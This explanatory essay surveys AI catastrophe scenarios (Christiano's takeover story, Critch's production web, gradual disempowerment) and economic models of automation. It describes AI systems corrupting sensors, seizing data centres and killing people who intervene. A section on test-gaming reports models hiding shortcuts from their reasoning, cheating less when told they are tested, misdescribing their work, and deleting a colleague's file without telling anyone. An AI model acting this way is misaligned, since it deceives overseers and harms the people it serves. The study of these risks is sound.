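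They also train watchdogs to explain what people should fear. For a time the warnings lead to real reforms. Eventually the watchdogs can produce frightening stories about anything, and people cannot tell which are true. Some auditors never find anything wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would understand.

The systems would have foreseen and prevented any catastrophe that cameras could record. In the end they corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the records with endless good news, so every measure that people built shows that all is well. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

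Drexler wanted competing AI systems to expose each other's mistakes, which raises the question of why none of them would gain by exposing this plot. Christiano answered that the plot must rely on events people cannot understand even when someone points out the danger. Competing systems are useful as critics only while people can judge which of them is right, so they may fail in that role long before they collude.

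Christiano's story has a worse outcome than he expects. In it, he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expects them to be. The story would be much less frightening if change came more slowly, because people would have longer to solve the problem with AI's help. In the discussion of his 2019 essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

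### Many machines with the same fault

These stories involve thousands of systems, along with rival companies and governments, and no single machine takes over the world. In that respect they are cases of distributed agency. But Christiano locates the fault in the machines' aims, not in interactions among machines that were each trying to help people. Each machine looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, and together they produce a world that people would approve of if they believed what they saw.

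This is quite different from two firms with loyal AI systems that drive each other into an unwanted race. An intent-aligned watchdog would explain to people, as well as it could, how the sensors might fail and suggest policies to prevent those failures. Aligned advisers and auditors would not hide a fraud. Solving intent alignment would therefore remove most of the danger in both stories. Christiano says the same of Critch's production web, though he does not think solving intent alignment would remove every serious risk from AI.

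The network does more to explain why nobody stops. In the 2021 story, people could still shut down the new factories for a while, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. If the United States and China could agree to stop together, experts would have time to find out what the factories were doing. Coordination would help only while people could still understand the factories and switch them off.

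Spreading work over many systems can both reduce and increase the risk from influence-seeking. *What failure looks like* says influence-seeking may be less likely to emerge if developers avoid training a whole process on its final results, because people will understand the reasoning better. That supports Drexler's preference for separate services with inspectable parts. But once influence-seekers exist, a messy economy gives them more opportunities than a single computer would.

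### Models that game their tests

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score through a loophole without doing the job properly. The Hugging Face attack was an example. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

A training run at Google closely parallels the crime figures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts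 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

Reports fell while offences rose. But this was a small run, separate from any production model, and Google discovered the problem because it could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. The drift Christiano describes becomes dangerous when people no longer have a second source of evidence like that.

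Developers can also make cheating rare. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI safety firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in December 2026. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and told no one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. Given that gap, gaming is very unlikely to be an unavoidable result of training, and published comparisons give customers a reason to choose the more honest model.

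But a low cheating rate is itself a proxy. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the graders had wrongly accused it. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, some models may look more honest in tests than they are in ordinary use, much as Christiano feared when he wrote about testing for niceness.

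A model can learn to behave better under test without seeking power, so this is weak evidence for part two. An Anthropic study published in August 2026 bears on part two more directly. According to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which suggests one way that gaming a measure could lead to worse behaviour.

These experiments studied models, whereas society-wide drift is a claim about institutions. In each case a researcher could still work out what the model had really done, and a developer or customer could still reject it. Evidence of drift would look more like a police force that adopted AI and recorded less crime each year, while independent victim surveys found as much crime as before and nobody managed to change the system.

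## The production web: automated companies that no longer need people

In Christiano's stories, the catastrophe starts with machines whose aims differ from the ones people meant to give them. Critch thinks humanity could also die out without any one machine, company or government causing it. In 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells one story of extinction several times. Each version changes the order of events and the companies and officials who carry them out, but humanity dies out in all of them.

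### From management software to a closed economy

In the first version, which Critch labels 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build a "management assistant", software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also direct their staff and settle conflicts. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

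Highly automated companies can negotiate and close deals faster than other firms. Those in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything once they have materials, electricity and a place to work. One company develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

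The companies now form what Critch calls a production web, which can keep operating without input from any company outside it. It still sells people an abundance of goods at very low prices. Roughly, each company tries to maximise production in its industry, but its actual objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers tuned these parameters to yield productive business practices when the software was new.

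Oversight weakens at the same time. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawyers find it hard to show any harm, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are getting cheap goods.

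Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone to keep producing, so less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humans can no longer survive.

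### The same ending by other routes

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs first. The new algorithm writes software from plain-language instructions, and companies that keep human programmers fall behind. Some firms use the coding software to build automated negotiators, and one later develops an assistant that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. Managers are among the last to lose their jobs, but the companies still form a closed web and people still die out.

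Version 1c changes how the banks and regulators behave. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, so nobody needs a new currency. Governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their plans will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules too or lose importance. When citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, officials find they could do this only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

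Critch also tells a much faster version, 1d, set over roughly two years. Its companies are decentralised autonomous organisations, businesses that run as software and make agreements through code. They offer people free houses, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. Later, some of the companies build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. Critch says a single dominant power could build such factories too, but he thinks competition makes them more likely because it favours whoever produces fastest.

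These versions show that Critch's argument requires that people lose the ability to track and restrain the companies at some point, but doesn't depend on which institution falls behind first or which company gets ahead of it. They are not independent evidence that the ending is likely, because Critch wrote all of them to end the same way.

### A group walking to a restaurant

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a group process that keeps going whichever participants carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route, and who is at the front can change along the way.

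It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend to leave the others. Critch suspects that some AI dangers are similar. Shutting down one company or aligning its software might do nothing to stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

Critch attributes the robustness to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does when a room gets too cold. In the production web, that mechanism is competition. A company that keeps a slow human step loses business to a faster rival, and then has to automate the step or shrink. Either way, the economy becomes more automated. Critch can therefore predict that machines will replace managers and engineers without predicting which they will replace first.

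Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent with wishes. Not all such processes are harmful. Hutchins's navigation team was robust in much the same way when it lost a vital instrument and settled into a new division of labour. Critch points to high-reliability organisations, whose routines prevent accidents, and to a proposal for companies to compete to invent better ways of regulating AI.

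The extinction in Critch's story can be correctly described in two ways. Many agents together destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant part and none mainly responsible. It is also true that the pressure to produce gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing in it. Critch regards these descriptions as complementary and thinks people may have to change both the agents and the competition between them. He leaves open how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

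The strength of the loop depends on how strongly companies compete. One admirer of the story objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big firms can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much. The admirer thought further work could address most of these points. Until someone does that work, the story gives much stronger support for a tendency towards automation than for the claim that almost every company must automate completely.

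### Batteries, steel and mining robots

Critch credits several earlier writers, including Scott Alexander. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. He imagines a factory owner who would like to pay the workers more but would then lose to cheaper rivals. Many of the rivals might also like to pay more, but any that raised wages first would lose to the rest.

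Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) comes closer to the production web. It describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve human life, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the batteries go into a car that takes a child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, each time for a good business reason. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, so the economy keeps growing but its growth no longer benefits anyone.

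In a simpler example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, the two could keep expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander doubted that such loops would form often. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies sold to those companies, so every chain of trade should end with a human customer. Chains of ownership should likewise end with human investors. He thought a loop could still arise by accident, and noted that two pricing programs once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also thought companies could drift gradually away from serving people. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each serves the next slightly imperfectly, the mine could end up doing something no human wants.

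Critch later retold the story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable. It places the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is mainly responsible for the technology. A smaller example in the same category is a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom then steal to get by, and the police use it to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests make the program's predictions come true and make it still harder for those people to find work.

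Critch and Russell divide the production web's development into four steps. AI first spreads because it helps its users. Companies then hand control to it because automation speeds up their internal work and automated companies prefer to deal with one another. People fail to agree on when or how much to slow down. Finally, the companies can produce and consume without people, so neither activity gives them a reason to protect human life.

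In their retelling, Critch and Russell explain further why the automated companies are so hard to stop. People who rely on the companies for food can't simply switch them off, much as some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. In the best case Critch and Russell imagine, a shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. They compare the production web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to regulate. But oil companies still have human owners and customers, so the comparison supports the claim that an industry can resist control but doesn't show whether one could do without people altogether.

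### The missing shareholders

In the discussion under Critch's story, Christiano considered a company whose AI system really is trying to do what its shareholders want. Like the companies in the story, it would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would do so to benefit its shareholders, and it would hand over the proceeds when they asked. Competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but Christiano couldn't see how it explained why the owners never get to spend anything.

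He asked what a loyal automated chief executive would do as the oxygen ran out. He answered that it should put as much effort into securing oxygen as into securing electricity for its factories, and that long before then it should have told the board where things were heading and asked for help. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also read the story as one in which the management assistants fail their own users, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

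Critch answered by describing the boardroom differently. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors ask for fewer of them. The system warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". All the boards wish the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder. The companies move further from what anyone wanted even though each system follows its instructions.

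He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A system might get 99.99% of the way to what people want at each step, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the errors accumulate and that nobody corrects them along the way, which people could do at regular board meetings, for example.

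Christiano replied that a system which satisfies its owners with each decision, while drifting away from what they really want, is a clear case of misalignment. If it takes someone's property and can't return it on request, it isn't doing what that person wants, no matter how many instructions it has followed.

Their disagreement was partly about a word, but a commenter pointed out that it also depended on how much work it takes to check a system. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a company that skipped the check would be giving in to competition. If it took a large share of the effort of training the system, the main problem would be the difficulty of alignment. Rohin Shah thought the story required both a failure to resist competition and a failure of alignment, and that fixing either would make it much less plausible, and Critch agreed.

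### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano also argued that owners who spend their wealth only on growth would come to own a larger share of the world, but far too slowly to matter. Their share would rise because everyone else spends part of their wealth on things such as food, safety and time with their children.

He supposed that on average owners reinvest 99% of what they earn while one person reinvests only 95%. If everyone gets the same rate of return, r, the others' wealth grows as e to the power 0.99rt over a time t, and this person's grows as e to the power 0.95rt. When the others have become 10,000 times richer, this person is richer by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900. Dividing the second factor by the first gives the change in this person's share of the world:

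10,000^(−0.04/0.99) ≈ 0.69

The share has fallen by a little under a third. Christiano's rough estimate was a fall of about half, so the exact figure is better for his argument. The same calculation works for people who reinvest less.

| Share of income reinvested | Wealth compared with the start | Share of the world compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900 times | 0.69 |
| 90% | about 4,300 times | 0.43 |
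| 50% | about 105 times | 0.01 |

Someone who spends half their income therefore loses almost all their relative position, although they are still about a hundred times richer than before. Keeping people alive should cost far less than half of income. If the economy grows 10,000-fold, everything the world produces today would be one ten-thousandth of the new total.

The result depends on several assumptions. This person must be a small part of an economy that grows at everyone else's rate. Property must be secure, with no taxes or wars. Acting on human values can cost money but must not slow anything down, so that a humane owner earns as much on each reinvested dollar as a ruthless one. The result also applies only to people who own something at the start, because a share of zero remains zero. Christiano pointed out that governments already transfer far more than this from people who save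 a lot to people who save little. He thought countries with low taxes might gradually gain on the others, but so slowly that losses from war would matter much more.

Christiano believed the disadvantage would be small even over cosmic periods, citing an argument by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term risks of AI. Shulman compared two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to fill it with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed and build its happy societies later. If its extra instructions slow its spacecraft by one part in a trillion, it falls behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. But this argument applies to goals that can wait. People need food, water and air the whole time, so a company can't put off protecting people until the competition is over.

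Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when companies that pursue only power might quickly overtake the rest. In his boardroom example, meetings with the board slow the company's growth, an effect that the savings calculation leaves out.

The same mathematics can be applied to the growth lost through human control. Suppose two companies start at the same size and reinvest everything, but human approval makes one grow 1% more slowly. When its rival has grown 10,000-fold, the slower company will still be 91% of the rival's size. If approval makes it grow 10% more slowly, it will be 40% of the rival's size, and if it grows half as fast, 1%. Christiano is therefore right if human control slows growth by a few per cent, and Critch is right if it slows growth by half. Drexler proposes that people guide a fast process from outside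 it, which would, if it works, keep the slowdown near the low end of this range.

Neither of them measured this cost. It probably varies widely between industries today, since a day's delay matters much more to a trading firm than to a company building a bridge. It could rise everywhere as machines get faster, because an hour of human thought would then hold up more machine work.

### Copying the winner

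Christiano challenged Critch to explain why ruthless companies would win. He argued that someone who cares about human flourishing can also invest for the future, and should do about as well as someone who wants power for its own sake.

In reply, Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. A group within A cares more about efficient business than about those values and builds fully automated companies. The group's changes are too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The companies make A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the group, and B tolerates a similar group of its own to keep up. People in B who want more influence can get it most easily by copying or investing in the companies that already have it.

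Critch combined this with Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members share values may coordinate better than mixed groups. Critch expected the parts of each culture that maximise production to cooperate so well that they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

Christiano asked for an example. Suppose the United States and China both have industries that make widgets. Competition would favour an American company that charged Chinese rivals for its methods over one that gave them away. An American who wanted to benefit the United States would also choose to charge. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. This shows that the companies could strike bargains, but it doesn't explain why they would bargain better with each other than the two countries could.

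Copying doesn't require such cooperation. Companies often imitate profitable rivals, so a harmful practice could spread even among people who dislike it. But they imitate a practice only after it has proved profitable, and if human control costs little, a company that cuts people out has little advantage for others to copy.

### Advisers that tell the truth

Shulman thought the story left out the people with the most power to stop it. In 2021 the US economy was worth more than $20 trillion and China's more than $14 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated than the world economy. Such powerful governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

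Suppose intent alignment works well enough that AI systems don't lie to their own users about an approaching catastrophe. Leaders with superintelligent advisers would learn that unregulated competition was likely to kill everyone, themselves included. The advisers could help each government stop any company that tried to escape its control. Only a handful of governments would have to agree with each other, and they could give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of everybody else. Shulman compared their motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, which is much stronger than the motive to cut carbon emissions for the good of the world.

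He allowed for exceptions. AI might let small countries or firms match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. The United States and China might also knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to imagine competition among company boards ending in extinction unless alignment had failed badly in both companies and governments.

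Critch was less confident that leaders would reach an agreement in time. He put the chance at 10% or more that this century would see a race to the bottom, in which two or more cultures steadily give up control and safety until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

Other writers have since questioned whether truthful advice would be enough. Climate scientists have given governments detailed and widely accepted warnings for decades, and governments still haven't done enough. Advice also helps only if someone asks for it and acts on it. One sceptic imagined an adviser that confirms the danger and recommends a sweeping reform of government, then explains that the law forbids it to help bring the reform about. An honest system might also tell its owner that it could build a more competitive successor, but with only a 90% chance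 that the successor would be aligned. An owner who was losing to rivals might accept that risk.

Defenders of Shulman's argument reply that the people who run organisations will want their own AI systems to be honest, if only for selfish reasons. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, the rest of society could use the courts against them.

Whether the danger is more like nuclear war or climate change depends largely on how it arrives. An adviser that predicts the deaths of a country's leaders within two years gives those leaders a motive like the fear of nuclear war. In Critch's story, however, the trouble builds up gradually while goods get cheaper, and the adviser might spend years predicting a disaster of uncertain date that would be expensive to prevent, which is much more like climate change. Shulman's argument is strong against the later part of the story, when the danger is plain,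 but only if governments can still shut the companies down at that point, and Critch assumes they can't.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends a later version of Christiano and Shulman's view. It argues that the most convincing scenarios of this kind either depend on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. The second outcome would still be bad for everyone else. Aligned companies might serve their shareholders perfectly while people without shares lost their wages and influence. That would be consistent with Christiano's calculation.

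### Slowing the web down

Critch has become much more pessimistic since 2021. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a chance of about 35% that the first development of AGI leads to extinction. He gave a further 50% chance that humanity survives that stage, gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI and then dies out. He expected most of this second risk to come between 2030 and 2040, through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. These are personal judgements, and they don't establish how much of a disadvantage human control is. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) stress that their scenarios, in which all or almost all humans die, are possibilities that people can work to avoid.

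The dispute affects what researchers should work on. Critch expected companies to make their AI systems reliable enough to serve their own interests, because doing so is profitable. He therefore wanted more new researchers to study how companies and countries with powerful AI could bargain with one another. Christiano replied that the companies in the story try to align their systems and fail, which is a reason to help them succeed. Kosoy added that people with aligned systems could ask those systems to design better ways of cooperating. That would help only if people adopted the designs before competition pushed people out of decision-making.

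Critch and Russell propose that governments regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs. Companies would report their use of computing power, as they already report their use of money. One or more institutions would monitor how automated systems interact across the world and assess whether people could still shut them down or redirect them. Auditing companies one at a time wouldn't be enough. An auditor who looked only at the steel company in Alexander's example would find a profitable business with a reliable customer. The auditor would have to trace both its sales and its purchases to discover that no human was buying anything.

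Critch chose to work on healthcare technology. He hopes that industries that care for people will gain enough from AI to keep pace with the rest of the economy, and will lobby for policies that keep people alive. These companies would still need living patients, even though they would face the same pressure to automate as others.

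## Gradual disempowerment: the argument step by step

Most institutions have needed people, if not as customers then as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people in large part because they need them, and that AI could remove that need. Critch's production web is mainly a story about companies. Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar idea to culture and the state as well, and they don't assume that any AI system deceives the people who run it.

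Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people will lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
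4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people could lose the ability to influence their own future, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case they could die out.

The first claim is compatible with wars and pollution. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that despite these, the human population has grown, become richer and lived longer. The fourth claim is close to Christiano's worry about measurable goals. A media company that earns money from attention may already sell things that are bad for its audience, and AI would help it sell more of them.

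### Votes, purchases and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues call votes and purchases explicit control, because people use them deliberately to get what they want. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people, even when nobody intends it, because institutions depend on people's work, taxes, consent or attention.

Suppose a government spends 10 billion on schools and clinics, and the healthier, better-educated workforce later pays 12 billion more in tax. A finance minister who cared nothing for the citizens would still approve the spending. If machines did all the work, the same schools and clinics might bring in no extra tax. The minister would then need another reason to pay for them, such as kindness or fear of losing an election.

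Explicit control also depends on implicit alignment. Most people can buy things only because somebody pays them to work. An election changes a government only if officials and soldiers, who are people with families and opinions, act on the result. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI-run systems but may live more comfortably than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

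### The economy

Workers receive about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. These figures overlap because the first describes who receives the country's income and the second describes how it is spent. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. The need for customers is why so much of the economy produces food, houses and holidays.

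Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, and people moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could learn the new jobs too, including management and investment. People may lose ground before AI can replace them entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could come to reflect those values less while people are still doing part of it.

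Companies have reasons to adopt AI beyond the competitive pressure that Critch describes. Software can be copied in minutes, while a skilled adult takes decades to raise and train. Employment law and payroll taxes apply to human workers, and the rules for AI are newer and less extensive. When people expect AI to take over a profession, students are also less likely to study for it and employers are less likely to train them, so human workers fall behind AI sooner.

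The first adopters mostly benefit, which encourages everyone else. 80,000 Hours imagines a later stage in which a board overrules its AI systems and the company's share price plunges, because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have the legal right to decide, but using it has become very expensive.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on a model of wages from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which divides all work into small tasks and has machines do a growing share of them. Production needs every task, so the ones that only people can do become bottlenecks. As machines speed up the rest, human work becomes more valuable and wages rise. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Eventually there is so little human-only work that some people have to compete with machines, and the wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

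Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the number of machines per worker. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage is

w = 0.5(1 − a)² / [a²/K + (1 − a)²]²

until *a* reaches K/(K + 1), after which it stays at 0.5. Their simulations start with 4.6 machines per worker. Keeping that number fixed, and setting wages and output at 100 when there is no automation, gives these results:

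| Share of tasks automated | Wage | Output | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 30% | 189 | 196 | 96% |
| 50% | 270 | 329 | 82% |
| 60% | 282 | 420 | 67% |
| 70% | 233 | 509 | 46% |
| 80% | 125 | 558 | 22% |
| 83% or more | 100 | 560 | 18% |

The wage peaks when machines do a little under 60% of the tasks. By about 82%, well before full automation, it has fallen back to its starting level, although output has grown more than fivefold. Rising wages in the early years are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

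In the simulations, people can also build more machines. When full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The model's single household owns all the machines, so it gets richer anyway, but a real worker with no investments would not.

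Relative disempowerment might look like a family whose income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. The family is better off, but its share of the economy is a fiftieth of what it was, and companies have much less reason to care what it wants to buy.

This could become absolute disempowerment if the family has to compete with AI-run companies for things in fixed supply, such as land. A doubled income doesn't help much if rents have risen tenfold. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their model, wages eventually fall to what a machine earns, even if some tasks always remain that only people can do. In one such simulation, wages peak after about ten years.

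### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs, customs, art and ways of talking about politics. It evolves as people copy some ideas and drop others. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to survive, which limits harmful ideas without preventing them. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding converts, and a movement that ruins its members' lives will usually run short of them.

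AI makes culture less dependent on people once it helps to create ideas and choose which ones spread, as well as storing and transmitting them. A story could pass between AI systems, changing along the way, without any person reading it. The ideas that spread best among AI systems need not be good for people or even make sense to them.

People will bring much of this about by choosing what they like. AI can produce entertainment cheaply, at any hour and to each person's taste, and an AI companion is never busy. Songwriters and news sites that refuse to use AI may lose their audiences to competitors that use it. 80,000 Hours describes media companies using AI to make increasingly addictive content, which starts as entertainment and becomes a tool of persuasion that can affect elections.

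In a mild version, people still write songs and argue about morals, but machines produce most of the culture, and more quickly. Customs might change faster than people can discuss whether they approve. In the absolute version, people no longer understand the culture they live in, or they absorb beliefs that lead them to harm themselves. For example, they might believe that humans should hand over their remaining decisions as soon as possible.

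Kulveit and colleagues give less precise evidence for culture than for the economy. Culture has no equivalent of GDP, and it is hard to say how much of it machines would have to produce before people lost their influence over it. But culture also affects what people buy and how they vote, so a shift in culture could weaken explicit control even if everyone kept their money and right to vote.

### The state

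Governments need citizens to pay taxes, work in offices and fight in wars. Even a dictator needs the police, and has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. These needs restrain governments that hold no elections, and in democracies they support the restraint elections provide.

If AI companies supply most of the tax revenue, the state depends less on its citizens' income. If AI systems write reports, process claims and monitor the population, the state needs fewer officials, and automated weapons reduce the need for soldiers. A ruler could then do things that once required the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might have objected or leaked the plan.

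Governments have strong reasons to automate. A country that refuses to automate its armed forces may fear losing to one that does, and automated offices could give citizens faster and cheaper services. Rulers who want more control will also like being able to watch more people with fewer staff. Drexler expects competition to leave senior people in charge of strategy, and they might well keep their titles. But 80,000 Hours warns that officials may not understand the AI systems behind important services well enough to change what those systems do.

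Under relative disempowerment, a state could still look after its citizens and hold honest elections, but AI systems would draft the laws, interpret them and run the departments, and nobody, including the election winners, could safely change much. Under absolute disempowerment, the state could ignore its citizens' needs or use force against them, and the citizens would have no work to withhold and no sympathetic soldiers to appeal to.

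### Why one system may not rescue another

People today use one system to correct another. Voters elect governments that regulate companies, customers boycott firms whose conduct offends them, and writers turn public opinion against bad laws. But if AI weakens human influence over the economy, people may not be able to rely on the state or public opinion to repair the damage.

But influence works in both directions. A government can regulate a company, and the company can use its profits to lobby the government. Public opinion can change what companies sell, and companies can pay to change public opinion. These links alone don't determine the outcome, because a healthy state might repair a failing economy just as easily as be corrupted by it. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic because AI would weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state at about the same time, so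 the system needed to correct the others would be failing too.

A reader of Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a related mistake among experts, who each assume that another field will supply the solution. For example, an economist might rely on the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist relies on states needing prosperous citizens. If everyone reasons this way, nobody checks whether any of these systems can do what experts in other fields rely on it to do.

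Taxing AI profits to support citizens shows how fixing a problem in one system can shift the burden to another. For example, a government might collect 100 a year, 80 from people's wages and purchases and 20 from companies. If AI then takes over nearly all the work, wages disappear and profits soar. The government could tax the AI companies, collect 300 and pay 200 to its citizens as a basic income. Everyone can be better off than before, and the government still has 100 for everything else.

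The government, however, now hardly depends on its citizens for revenue. A general strike would once have threatened most of that revenue, but now almost no one has a job. The AI companies could take away nearly all of it by leaving. Citizens, meanwhile, depend on the government for their whole income, whereas people with jobs could support themselves even under a bad government.

Suppose a later government wants more money for a war. It could halve the basic income and have another 100 to spend. Under the old arrangement, impoverishing the workforce would have reduced tax revenue, but this government would lose none. The loss of votes might still stop it. But citizens would then depend almost entirely on elections for protection, when the state had fewer practical reasons to respect the results.

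The tax solves the problem of lost wages, and with so little work available, most people would probably need it or something like it to live. But it cannot replace the bargaining power that came with those wages, and it makes people depend more on the state for their security just as the state is ceasing to need them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes one such tax, to be passed before governments lose their incentive to help. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process.) It compares the danger to that of countries that live on oil money, but wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among those where most citizens live in abject poverty. Rulers in both countries have spent heavily from oil money on citizens who have little say in government, which looks more like relative disempowerment. Passing the tax early would at least start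 the payments while voters still had leverage, although a later government could repeal it.

### How complete the replacement has to be

Much of the argument depends on AI replacing nearly all the human work that institutions need, and the wage model shows why. Suppose automation stops at 83% of tasks and the number of machines grows tenfold. The remaining human tasks become severe bottlenecks, and wages rise to about 15 times their starting level. With the same number of machines but full automation, wages stay at their starting level, and workers' share of output falls to about 2%.

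Nearly complete automation falls between these results. At 99% automation, wages start to recover only once there are more than 99 machines per worker, over 20 times as many as at the start, so recovery might take a long time. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of rapid automation that leaves many harder tasks for people. Wages collapse at first and begin growing again around the ninth year. They also find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even when machines could do them.

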